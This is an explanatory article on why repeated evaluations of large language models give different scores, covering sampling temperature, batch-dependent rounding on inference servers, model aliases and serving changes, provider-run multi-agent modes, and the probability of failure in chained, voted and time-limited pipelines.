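# Why the Same LLM Evaluation Gives Different Results Over Time: Chained Calls, Server Load and Changing APIs

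## How a multi-call pipeline produces a score, and what can change between runs

An evaluation of a large language model consists of a set of tasks, a system that attempts them, and a grader that marks each attempt as a success or a failure. The result is usually one percentage, the pass rate, which people use to choose between models or to decide whether a new version is safe to release. Most evaluators use a model that runs on the machines of a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. They reach it through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests and getting text back.

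An evaluation with the same tasks and code can produce a score of 71% on Monday and 66% on Thursday. Some of the difference is chance, because language models generate text partly at random. Some may come from the provider, which can change its machines, software or even the model without the evaluator doing anything. A multi-call pipeline answers one request through several model calls, made in sequence, in parallel or both. This makes both problems worse, because two runs (complete executions of the pipeline on one task) can diverge at each call.

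### From a question to a pass or a fail

Here is an invented task: "Using their annual reports, say whether Alder or Birch grew its revenue faster last year, and by how many percentage points." Alder's revenue grew 13%, from 400 to 452 million, and Birch's grew 10%, from 250 to 275 million. The right answer is Alder, by 3 percentage points.

A small pipeline might handle this with a planner that splits the task, two workers that answer the sub-tasks and a checker that reviews their work and writes the final answer. Another model call grades that answer. The harness is the code that connects the calls. It builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps the history and enforces limits on time and steps. Its design can greatly affect the score. OpenAI reports in *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) that one model's score on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when the harness kept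 the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories.

The planner goes first. The model writes its plan one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word (about 3.5 English characters for Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*). For each position the model computes a score $z_i$ for every candidate token, and the sampling code turns the scores into probabilities and draws one:

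$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the draw is. Suppose the plan so far reads "one sub-task per", and at $T=1$ the next token is "company" with probability 0.6 and "year" with probability 0.4. About four runs in ten then split the work by year. At $T=0.5$ about three in ten do, and at $T=0$ the model always picks the most probable token, "company". If the work is split by company, each worker computes one growth rate, but if it is split by year, each worker only looks up two revenues and the checker has to do all the arithmetic.

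A different plan doesn't necessarily change the score. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that in business processes, variation inside the system may not matter if the results are equivalent for the process. Both plans can produce "Alder, by 3 points", though they may differ in how often they do.

Many current models no longer let developers set the temperature to zero to reduce variation between runs. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting whenever reasoning is on, along with any request for log probabilities (the logarithms of the model's token probabilities). On GPT-6 Astra, reasoning is always on. Real Python notes that Anthropic's API rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has also withdrawn two related sampling controls, top-p and top-k, for those models. Where a temperature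 of zero is still available, Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs.

### What stands behind the model's name

Every request names a model. The name may be a snapshot, which is meant to stay fixed and traditionally includes a date, or an alias, which the provider may point to newer models. The two can look the same. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows that OpenAI repointed `chat-latest` on June 24, 2026 and again on August 6, so a long evaluation using that alias could have switched models partway through.

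A snapshot fixes the model's weights (the numbers produced by training) but not the serving stack, which is the routing, hardware, numerical precision, software and caches between the API and the weights. Anthropic states that its request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change while the model name stays the same, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behavior. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers without changing the weights. Even if a speedup like this changed no tokens, it could raise a pass rate because more runs would finish within the evaluator's time limit.

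The server processes each request in a batch with whatever other users have sent at that moment, and the makeup of the batch can change the last digits of the calculation. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, that change can be enough to swap their ranking.

Other settings are partly hidden. The provider chooses the default reasoning effort, which controls how much a model thinks before it answers. Anthropic's *메시지 생성*, the Korean edition of its API reference, describes an option that lets the model decide when and how much to think. Another option, which developers must turn on, sends a request to a substitute model if the first one declines it on policy grounds. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* describes safety classifiers that may block an answer or pause it for several seconds while they review it.

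### Workers, checker and grader

The two workers now start in parallel. Each calls a search tool to find an annual report, and the search results can change between runs. The search engine may rank a news article above the report, or return nothing because the evaluator has hit a rate limit. Birch may have published restated figures since the last run. The harness also limits how long each worker can take. If a worker is too slow, the harness tries again or gives up, so a run that would have been correct can fail. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) allowed 120 seconds per question and counted every timeout as a wrong answer. This is defensible because a user would not get an answer either, but it means the paper's accuracy figures partly measure speed.

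Retry and step limits can largely determine the result. *ARIA* (2026), which describes a system for testing car infotainment software, repeated six scenarios five times each under identical conditions. Most of the variation came from runs that ended in an error after using up their retries or steps. Scenarios with one to three navigation steps gave the same outcome every time, while those with more than seven were unstable. Six scenarios are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is consistent with each extra step adding another chance to fail.

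The checker receives both growth rates. It may catch a worker's error, miss it, or change a figure that was right. If it writes "Alder grew faster, by roughly three points", the grader, a model that has the reference answer, must assess whether "roughly three" is close enough. The grader could accept that text in one run and reject the same text in the next.

An evaluator can measure this last effect separately by saving the transcripts and grading them again. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, did this three times for each of two models. With only the grader's judgment changing, the scores had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points. Three complete reruns, with a fresh agent each time, gave 1.21 and 0.70. For the second model, the grader alone appears to vary more than the whole system, probably because three repetitions give only a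 rough estimate of a standard deviation. Still, the grader's share of the variation is clearly not negligible.

The verdict on the Alder and Birch question is a one or a zero. The pass rate is the average of many such entries.

### One request that starts several agents

People can end up testing a pipeline without having built one. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026 with a setting called "ultra", which by default coordinates four agents in parallel (an agent here is a model that works on a task in several steps, with tools). To a ChatGPT user, ultra looks like another effort level. Sebastian Raschka lists it as the highest of six, in a menu with 72 possible configurations.

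*GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement, reports that the flagship model Sol scores 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, while Sol Ultra, a multi-agent system, scores 91.9%. On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, Sol scores 90.4% and Sol Ultra scores 92.2%. The running text of the announcement credits the 92.2% to "GPT-5.6 Sol", so a reader who skips the results table will mistake the multi-agent score for a single agent's.

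Developers can turn on the same mechanism for a single API request. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a root agent then creates subagents, which can create more subagents. By default, three can be active at once besides the root, but there is no fixed limit on their total number or the depth of the tree. OpenAI adds instructions that the developer can't edit or remove, and turns on automatic condensing of long histories even if the request doesn't mention it. The response records the creation of each subagent, so an evaluator can count them, but the messages between agents are encrypted. In effect, the provider now runs the planner and part of the harness, and the plan may differ between runs. OpenAI recommends a single agent to anyone who needs "a fixed, deterministic execution graph". GPT-6 also supports this feature.

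### Who controls each source, and which runs it affects

Mustahsan and colleagues sort the sources of variation by component (task, agent, environment, evaluation framework, scoring function) and find that benchmarks seldom quantify any of them. Sorting the sources by whether they affect each run separately or many runs together is more useful for someone comparing Monday's score with Thursday's.

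| Source | Who controls it | Independent or all at once? | Can the evaluator see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled tokens | Provider; evaluator only where the API accepts a temperature | Independent | Yes, in the output text |
| Numerical results | Provider, and indirectly the other users whose requests fill the batch | Both: batches differ by request, load differs by hour | No |
| Routing and hardware | Provider | Both: each request takes its own route, but a change of machines affects many | Rarely |
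| The plan | Evaluator through the prompt; provider in multi-agent modes | Independent, while model and prompt stay the same | Yes in the evaluator's own harness, partly in a provider's |
| Retries and timeouts | Evaluator sets the limits; provider's speed determines how often runs hit them | Both: one call may stall, or a whole hour may be slow | Yes, if the harness logs them |
| Tool results | Operators of the websites and services | Often all at once | Yes, if the harness saves them |
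| Hidden settings and added text | Provider | Mostly all at once | Seldom |
| Model version | Provider; evaluator chooses between snapshot and alias | All at once | The name, yes; changes behind an alias, only if the provider announces them |
| Grader | Evaluator chooses model and prompt; provider serves the model | Both | Yes, by grading saved transcripts again |

### Sampling variation and occasion variation

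The third column leads to a distinction between sampling variation and occasion variation, which determines how far an evaluator can trust an average. An occasion is a stretch of time, such as an hour or a day, over which one can treat serving conditions as constant. Sampling variation is the difference between runs under constant conditions. Occasion variation is the difference in the true pass rate between occasions, and all runs on the same occasion share it.

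Suppose an evaluator repeats the Alder and Birch task on $D$ days, with $m$ runs a day. If the days vary independently of one another, the variance of the measured pass rate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_o^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_s^2}{Dm}$$

where $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation of the true pass rate from day to day, and $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of a single run within a day, roughly $p(1-p)$. More runs on the same day shrink the second term and do nothing to the first.

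In a made-up example, the long-run pass rate is 70% and the day-to-day standard deviation is 3 points. With 100 runs on a single day, the standard error is 5.5 points, mostly from sampling. With 10,000 runs on that day, sampling contributes less than half a point, but the standard error is still 3.0 points. Spreading just 1,000 runs over ten days reduces it to 1.7 points. An evaluator with 10,000 runs on one day would normally report a 95% margin of about 0.9 points, which accounts only for sampling. The margin for the long-run rate is closer to 6 points, so the narrower one is correct for that day but not for next week.

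The usual formulas do not prevent this mistake. Mustahsan and colleagues divide the variance of a score into variance between tasks and variance between trials of the same task. If all the trials run on one afternoon, a slowdown that affects them all equally changes the average score but neither part of the variance.

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to server load. Some providers insert the current date into the system prompt, the block of instructions that precedes the user's text, and *Dating the Model* (2026) found that this hidden date affects evaluation results. With the date held fixed, the model returned identical outputs on every run. An evaluator who repeated the test within a single day would therefore have seen no variation, even though the score could have changed the next day.

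## Laboratory tests of inference servers: how load changes an answer at temperature zero

The same request can produce different text even at temperature zero. Researchers can find out why by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own machines, where they control the traffic and can read the scores the model assigns to possible tokens.

### Why the order of addition matters

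Computers round fractions, and the formats that language models use round them coarsely. One common format, BF16, stores a number in 16 bits and keeps only two or three significant digits. Between 1 and 2, neighboring BF16 numbers are 0.0078125 apart, and the computer has to round every result to one of them. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, later published as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0:

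- Starting with the two small numbers gives 0.0043. Adding 1.0 makes 1.0043, which is closer to 1.0078125 than to 1, so the result is 1.0078125.
- Starting with 0.0016 and 1.0 gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 makes 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

In FP32, a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits, both orders give the same result for these numbers, although other sums still differ in the last digit. A language model adds thousands of products to compute each number passed from one layer to the next, so such differences have many chances to arise.

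### How other people's requests change the order

To produce a token, a GPU (the type of chip that runs most language models) has to read the model's weights from memory. It can use one reading for many requests, so processing requests together in a batch is very efficient. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a server produced 845 tokens per second for ten simultaneous requests and 931 for eleven. Batch size rises and falls with traffic.

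The routines that do the arithmetic on a GPU are called kernels. When the batch is large, each of the GPU's cores can add up one request's numbers from beginning to end. When the batch is small, some cores would be idle, so a typical kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the partial results. This is faster but adds the numbers in a different order. A batch-invariant kernel uses the same order whatever else is in the batch, but is somewhat slower.

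Batch-invariant kernels alone do not guarantee identical answers. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detent* that the serving software chooses a kernel partly by the number of tokens in the batch, and different kernels can round the same sum differently. Servers also cache intermediate results for recently processed text, and how much of a prompt they can reuse affects how the numbers are grouped. An evaluator who sends the same prompt twice could therefore get different answers even if the traffic stays the same.

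Horace He explains in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) that generating text normally involves no operations that add numbers in the order GPU threads finish, and Gond and colleagues agree. Some operations used in training do add numbers this way. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results. This is evidence against an older explanation, repeated by Yuan and colleagues, that answers vary because parallel threads can finish in a different order each time and add their results to a shared total as they finish.

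Tests on whole models support him. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, processed each text twice on its own before trying it in a batch, and the two solo runs matched on every token. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), several models returned identical log probabilities in repeated runs, even with about 120,000 tokens of context. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests will therefore normally return the same results. A customer of a hosted model can't arrange this, because other customers' requests are part of the set. A model can therefore look perfectly repeatable in a test on an idle private server but still give varying results behind a busy API.

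### From a rounding error to a different text

Most rounding differences have no visible effect, because the most likely token is far ahead of the second. Yuan and colleagues report a case where the top two were close. In one run, their model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, and wrote "know". In another run of the same prompt on a different set-up, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, and the model wrote "have". The six-point lead in the first run corresponds to a difference in scores of only 0.125, which is a single rounding step in BF16 for scores between 16 and 32.

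Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured where such flips occur by comparing 32,640 token choices that a small model made when each request ran alone with the same choices made in a batch of 32. The model ran in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer steps than BF16. Batching changed 62 choices, or 0.19%. In all 62, the two leading scores were less than 0.05 apart, which corresponds to probabilities of roughly 51% and 49% if all other tokens have negligible probability. Only 4.3% of the choices were that close. In the Alder and Birch example, the planner gave "company" a probability of 60% and "year" 40%. Their scores are 0.4 apart, so that choice would almost never flip.

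Larger models behave similarly. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) found flips at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models in BF16, counting each answer only up to its first difference. In four of the models, the replacement token was always one of the top three candidates.

One flipped token can change the rest of an answer, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Gond and colleagues sent 350 chat prompts to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent them again at a rate of six per second. The two versions of an answer typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512, but once they differed, they diverged rapidly. When Chu and colleagues corrected the computation only at the positions where a token had flipped, every answer matched its reference again. Llama-3.1-8B needed one correction per answer on average.

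The effect does not simply grow with traffic. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's experiments, batches of 16, 32 and 64 gave identical error statistics, probably because the software added numbers in the same order for all three. With 512-token texts, one model showed no batch effect at any size they tried, but with 384-token texts the effect appeared at batches of 8 and 16, though not 32. Testing only 512-token texts would have missed it.

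### One prompt, 1,000 times

In his best-known experiment, Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

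He then repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, and all 1,000 texts were identical. This is strong evidence that the original kernels caused the variation, since the model, prompt and temperature were the same. The new kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard server took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers and the deterministic one took 55. He reduced the 55 seconds to 42 with a better kernel for attention (the step in which the model relates each token to earlier ones).

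The experiment had no grader, so the 80 versions of the biography don't show that an evaluation score would change. Feynman was born in Queens, which is in New York City, so all 1,000 responses would have given his birthplace correctly.

### Many changed answers, little change in accuracy

Xin and colleagues measured accuracy directly by giving a standard server the 1,319 school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark eight at a time, then 64 at a time, then all at once, which overloaded it. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the text changed with the load on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the text changed on 484 and the final answer on 16. Yet between the lightest and heaviest loads, Qwen's total of correct answers rose by only four and Llama's fell by one.

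Qwen's accuracy could have fallen by at most 2.5 points, if all 33 of its changed answers had gone from right to wrong. If each change had been equally likely to raise or lower the score, the typical net change would have been about six problems, or less than half a point. The actual change was well within that range.

Yuan and colleagues found much larger swings. They tested four models at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The most extreme case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes long chains of thought before it answers. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation across the set-ups of 9.2 percentage points in BF16, 5.7 in FP16 and zero in FP32. But AIME has only 30 problems, so 9.2 points is fewer than three of them. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard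 deviation in BF16 was 1.0 point.

The 12 set-ups differ in hardware as well as batch size, so the table shows accuracy at temperature zero with only the load changing. "Low", "medium" and "high" mean 8, 64 and 1,319 simultaneous problems in the tests by Xin and colleagues, and batches of 8, 16 and 32 in those by Yuan and colleagues.

| Test | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xin and colleagues: Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSM8K | 93.7% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
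| Xin and colleagues: Llama-3.1-70B, GSM8K | 94.7% | 94.9% | 94.6% |
| Yuan and colleagues: DeepSeek distilled model, AIME, two A100 GPUs | 46.7% | 46.7% | 36.7% |
| Same, four A100 GPUs | 43.3% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| Yuan and colleagues: DeepSeek distilled model, MATH500, two A100 GPUs | 87.0% | 86.2% | 85.8% |
| Same, four A100 GPUs | 85.4% | 88.6% | 87.0% |

On two GPUs, accuracy seemed to fall as the batch grew, but on four it was higher with the largest batch than with the smallest. Neither type of GPU made accuracy consistently more stable. Token probabilities fluctuated slightly more in small batches than in large ones, the opposite of what one would expect if busy servers were less precise.

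On AIME in BF16, the length of the DeepSeek model's answer to a given question had an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across set-ups. For Qwen2.5-7B, which does not write long chains of thought, it was 211 tokens. In a pipeline that limits time or tokens, a rounding difference could therefore turn a success into a failure without making the reasoning any worse.

Numerical precision matters more consistently than batch size. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found 320 flips in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32 over the same number of token choices. The smallest score differences they observed were eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, as expected from the number of digits each format stores. FP32 needs about twice the memory and time, so providers have good reason to avoid it. Serving software can matter too. In *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), the DeepSeek distilled model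 scored 78.6% on GSM8K with one program and 74.1% with another, both using batches of four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the largest gap between any two programs was 0.2 points.

The numerical effect is hard to see when sampling is on. Yuan and colleagues also ran the DeepSeek model at a temperature of 0.7, with 64 attempts at each AIME problem. Across six set-ups, the standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.4 points in BF16 and 0.7 in FP32. Random sampling alone could produce variation of that size. Many hosted models no longer accept a temperature of zero, so most evaluators now work in conditions closer to this test.

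Flips are similarly rare in safety tests. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar compared models' responses to the same prompts under different batch conditions. An initial comparison found 63 candidate changes, but closer review traced most of them to the scoring and left 17 real changes in behavior, or 0.16% of the full set. A separate test varied which requests shared a batch and found no overall effect, although it could have missed a shift smaller than 4.7 points.

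These tests do not show that a hosted model is less accurate at busy hours. When rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, the change can make a failing run pass as easily as it can make a passing run fail. Heavy traffic could still lower the pass rate in other ways, such as by slowing answers past a time limit, which these tests did not impose. Only measuring the hosted service at different hours can show whether its results get worse when it is busy.

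### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few that score highest for it. Other people's requests could affect this choice in two ways.

The first is a near-tie between experts. If rounding changes which expert scores higher, the token goes through different weights, and a tiny error can become a large one. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) describes this mechanism, and *MoE Pretraining* (2026) reports that it made training runs diverge, while a comparable model without experts was far more stable. That evidence comes from training, where errors feed into the weights, and the comparison is less clear for serving. In Xin and colleagues' GSM8K test, load changed more texts for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which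 uses experts, than for Llama-3.1-70B, which does not. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Llama was less stable in a stricter test that compared every bit of the log probabilities.

Load could affect an answer more directly if each expert accepted only a limited number of tokens per batch. Other users' tokens could then fill an expert, and yours would have to go to another expert or skip it. *DiFR* (2025) lists such limits as a source of variation, but according to *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025), ordinary inference does not impose them. He's experiment also counts against this explanation. It used Qwen3-235B-A22B, a mixture-of-experts model, and changing the order of addition made all 1,000 texts identical, which would not have happened if full experts had been rejecting tokens. A provider could still use capacity limits on its own servers, but none of these experiments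 shows one doing so.

### Deterministic serving modes and their cost

vLLM and SGLang, the two open-source serving programs used in most of these experiments, now offer modes that remove the effect of the batch. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, its mode is still in beta but works on recent NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips. The developers have verified it on many models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar option that is off by default. With a fixed random seed, both programs can also repeat answers exactly at temperatures above zero.

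Estimates of how much deterministic modes slow inference vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which announced SGLang's deterministic mode, reports an average slowdown of 34% for a small model on one GPU. Xin and colleagues tested larger models on four GPUs and found that each token took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long in SGLang's mode and 2.8 to 10.3 times as long in vLLM's. Some of the largest slowdowns occurred because requests arrived faster than the server could handle them, so the queue kept growing. Gond and colleagues found that a single request for a deterministic answer could slow down all the others. When one of eleven requests needed a deterministic answer, total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

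Newer methods have much less overhead. Xin and colleagues fix the few values through which the batch affects the choice of kernel, which adds 4% to 17% to the time per token. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant, with an overhead of 5% to 7%. Gond and colleagues let the server run normally, check the tokens of selected requests with a fixed order of addition, and redo any that differ. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large mixture-of-experts model, describes batch-invariant kernels for the whole model with "minimal performance overhead".

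*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the results of He's batch-invariant kernels still depend on the type of GPU, so a provider that spreads traffic over several types could return different texts for the same request. Batch-invariant modes can also have bugs. In April 2026, monishver11's *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`* traced an intermittent test failure to vLLM's batch-invariant mode on one type of NVIDIA GPU.

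These modes are server settings, so a customer of a hosted model can't turn them on. Someone who evaluates an open-weight model can run the same tasks with the mode on and off to see how much of the variation comes from the batch. Kadadekar did this with 55 cases that had looked unstable. On the standard vLLM server, 22 of them changed label when the batch changed, and none did in batch-invariant mode.

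## What probability theory predicts for chained and divided tasks

In the laboratory tests, server load changed the text of many answers but the grades of only a few. Those tests mostly graded single answers. A pipeline feeds each answer into later calls, so a small change per call could affect the final score much more than it affects a single grade. How much more depends largely on whether the calls fail independently or together.

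### How a small loss grows along a chain

Suppose a pipeline makes $n$ calls and needs all of them to be right. If each call succeeds with probability $p$, whatever happens in the others, the chance that all succeed is $p$ multiplied by itself $n$ times:

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Six calls at 97% give a pass rate of 83.3%, and six at 95% give 73.5%, so losing two points per call lowers the pipeline's pass rate by almost ten points. A small change in the per-call pass rate $p$ changes the pass rate of $n$ chained calls by about $np^{n-1}$ times as much, which is roughly five times in this example. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves an upper limit of $e^{-\varepsilon n}$ on the pipeline's pass rate, where $\varepsilon = 1-p$ is the failure rate per call.

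In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solve the formula for the chain length at which the pass rate falls to a given level $s$, which is $\ln s / \ln p$. The pass rate drops below one half at 69 steps if each step is 99% reliable, and at 139 steps if each is 99.5% reliable. They assume that every step is equally reliable and independent of the others, and that the model never corrects a mistake.

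The same reasoning gives the chance that a pipeline fails to repeat itself exactly. If each call has a probability $d$ of returning a different text from the one it returned before for the same input, then

$$P(\text{some divergence}) = 1-(1-d)^n$$

For $d = 0.05$ and 20 calls, the probability of at least one difference is 64%. The formula applies only up to the first difference, because later calls then receive different inputs. It also doesn't give the probability that the grade changes.

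### Errors that calls share

Suppose that $p$ is 97% on half of days and 93% on the other half. If all six calls share the day's conditions, the six-call chain passes 83.3% of the time on good days and 64.7% on bad ones. If the provider instead sent each call independently and at random to a better or worse server, every call would succeed 95% of the time and the chain would pass 73.5% of the time, every day.

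The long-run averages in the two cases are nearly the same (73.5% and 74.0%), so averaging over many days can't distinguish them. But when the calls share conditions, a four-point difference per call produces variation of almost 19 points between occasions.

Many pipelines try to reduce errors by making the same call several times and taking the majority answer. If three calls are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right with probability

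$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 0.972$$

If a backend change makes all three calls fail on the same questions, the majority vote fails on them too, and accuracy stays at 90%.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a formula for cases in between. With probability $\rho$ all the calls share one outcome, and otherwise they are independent. The vote then fails with probability

$$\rho\varepsilon + (1-\rho)V_N$$

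where $V_N$ is the failure rate of a vote among $N$ independent calls. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, a three-way vote fails 5.0% of the time instead of 2.8%, and no number of extra calls can bring that below 3%.

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), about a mathematics competition, expresses the loss from correlation as an effective number of votes, $N/(1+(N-1)\rho)$, where $N$ is the number of votes and $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as only 2.6 independent ones. However, *Odds Law* (2026) shows that correlation alone does not determine how accurate a very large vote can be. As the number of votes grows, the majority fails only where the shared conditions make each call more likely to be wrong than right.

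Voting can help even on a bad day, because each call in the example is still right 93% of the time. If the errors within a day are independent, a three-way vote at every step raises the accuracy of each step from 97% to 99.7% on good days and from 93% to 98.6% on bad days. The gap in whole-chain accuracy between good and bad days shrinks from almost 19 points to less than 7. Voting therefore helps if a backend change makes every call slightly less reliable, but not if the change makes the model misread particular questions every time.

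Even different models often make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Weaker models probably explain part of the gap, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Chen (2026) found in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could have got those right. Repeated calls to one hosted model probably share even more errors.

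Chen also proves that pairwise correlations do not determine how often all the calls fail together. If three calls each fail half the time and no two are correlated, all three might fail together in a quarter of runs, or never. An evaluator therefore has to count joint failures directly.

### When the number of sub-tasks is random

So far $n$ has been fixed, but a planner may divide the same task differently each time. *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation* (Gupta, Bhatia and Li, 2026) describes a deployed Adobe system that answers questions about product documentation. Given the same question twice, the system started four parallel searches in one run and three in the other.

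The law of total variance separates the effect of the plan from everything else. If $Y$ is the result of a run and $K$ is the number of sub-tasks, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid K)] + \mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid K])$$

The first term is the average variance among runs with the same plan. The second is the variance between the averages for different plans.

Suppose a planner creates three sub-tasks in half of its runs and six in the other half. Each sub-task succeeds 97% of the time and takes 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 4 seconds. The pipeline runs the sub-tasks one after another and succeeds only if they all succeed.

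| Result | Three sub-tasks | Six sub-tasks | Variance within plans | Variance between plans | Share due to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 91.3% | 83.3% | 0.109 | 0.0016 | 1.4% |
| Running time | 30 s | 60 s | 72 s² | 225 s² | 76% |

The choice of plan explains most of the variation in running time but almost none of the variation in passes and failures. The pass rate can still change substantially if the mix of plans changes. If a change at the provider reduced the share of three-part plans from 80% to 20%, the pass rate would fall by 4.8 points, even if each sub-task stayed equally reliable.

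The example assumes that smaller sub-tasks are no easier than larger ones. If dividing the work into six parts raised each part's success rate to 98.5%, both plans would pass about 91% of the time. Dividing the work more finely can also help by keeping each call's input short, but it adds handoffs where information can get lost.

### Slow calls, timeouts and dropped branches

We now add a 75-second limit to the same pipeline and assume that running times follow a normal distribution and don't depend on whether the answer is right. Plans with three sub-tasks almost always finish in time. Plans with six exceed the limit in about 6% of runs, so the overall pass rate is 84.7%. If heavy load makes every call take 20% longer, the six-part plans exceed the limit in 40% of runs and the overall pass rate falls by 14 points to 70.7%, although the model's answers are as accurate as before.

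When workers run in parallel, the slowest one determines the running time. If six workers each have a 2% chance of missing a time limit, at least one misses it in 11% of runs. This rises to 26% of runs if each worker has a 5% chance.

Retries help much less when the whole service is slow. If a second attempt were independent of the first, one retry would reduce a worker's 5% chance of a timeout to 0.25%, and only 1.5% of runs would lose a worker. But if half of the second attempts also time out because the server is still overloaded, 14% of runs lose a worker. Retries also use up the pipeline's remaining time and add to the server's load.

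A retry can also do damage if the first request succeeded but the confirmation never arrived. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which simple retries of this kind repeated the original action in 53% of trials.

If the harness drops a branch and continues, the effect depends on what the branch was for. A pipeline that loses one of three votes may still answer correctly. In the Alder and Birch example, a checker that receives only Alder's growth rate can guess which company grew faster but can't calculate the difference.

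The way the harness records these failures can raise or lower a score. Wang and colleagues examined 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. An evaluator who looked only at the answers would have blamed the model. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) report that three models used up their daily quotas on short tasks before reaching the long ones, and the missing runs inflated their pass rates.

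### Why real chains often do better than the formula

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the chain formula by giving 19 models sub-tasks in simulated web services, first separately and then in chains of up to 20. For chains of two, multiplying the separate success rates predicted the average success rate almost exactly. For chains of 20, it predicted 41.4%, but the models passed 74.4%. These figures leave out two simulated services in which no model completed the full chain.

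Part of the gap arises because the grading covered only the final sub-task and the earlier steps that later ones depended on. The typical successful run needed just 14 calls, so the effective $n$ was below 20. The authors also suggest that success is correlated across steps, because a model that handles the early part of a simulated service tends to handle the rest. They do not measure how much each explanation contributes.

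Khanal and colleagues argue that positive correlation between errors pushes long tasks below $p^n$. But for two calls with a fixed success rate $p$, the chance that both succeed is

$$P(\text{both succeed}) = p^2 + \mathrm{Cov}(X_1, X_2)$$

where $X_i$ is 1 if call $i$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Positive correlation therefore raises the pass rate. Khanal and colleagues are right that it makes the number of errors more variable, but this means more runs with no errors as well as more runs with many. Their models did pass fewer very long tasks than short ones (52.1% against 76.3%), which could simply mean that the long tasks had harder steps.

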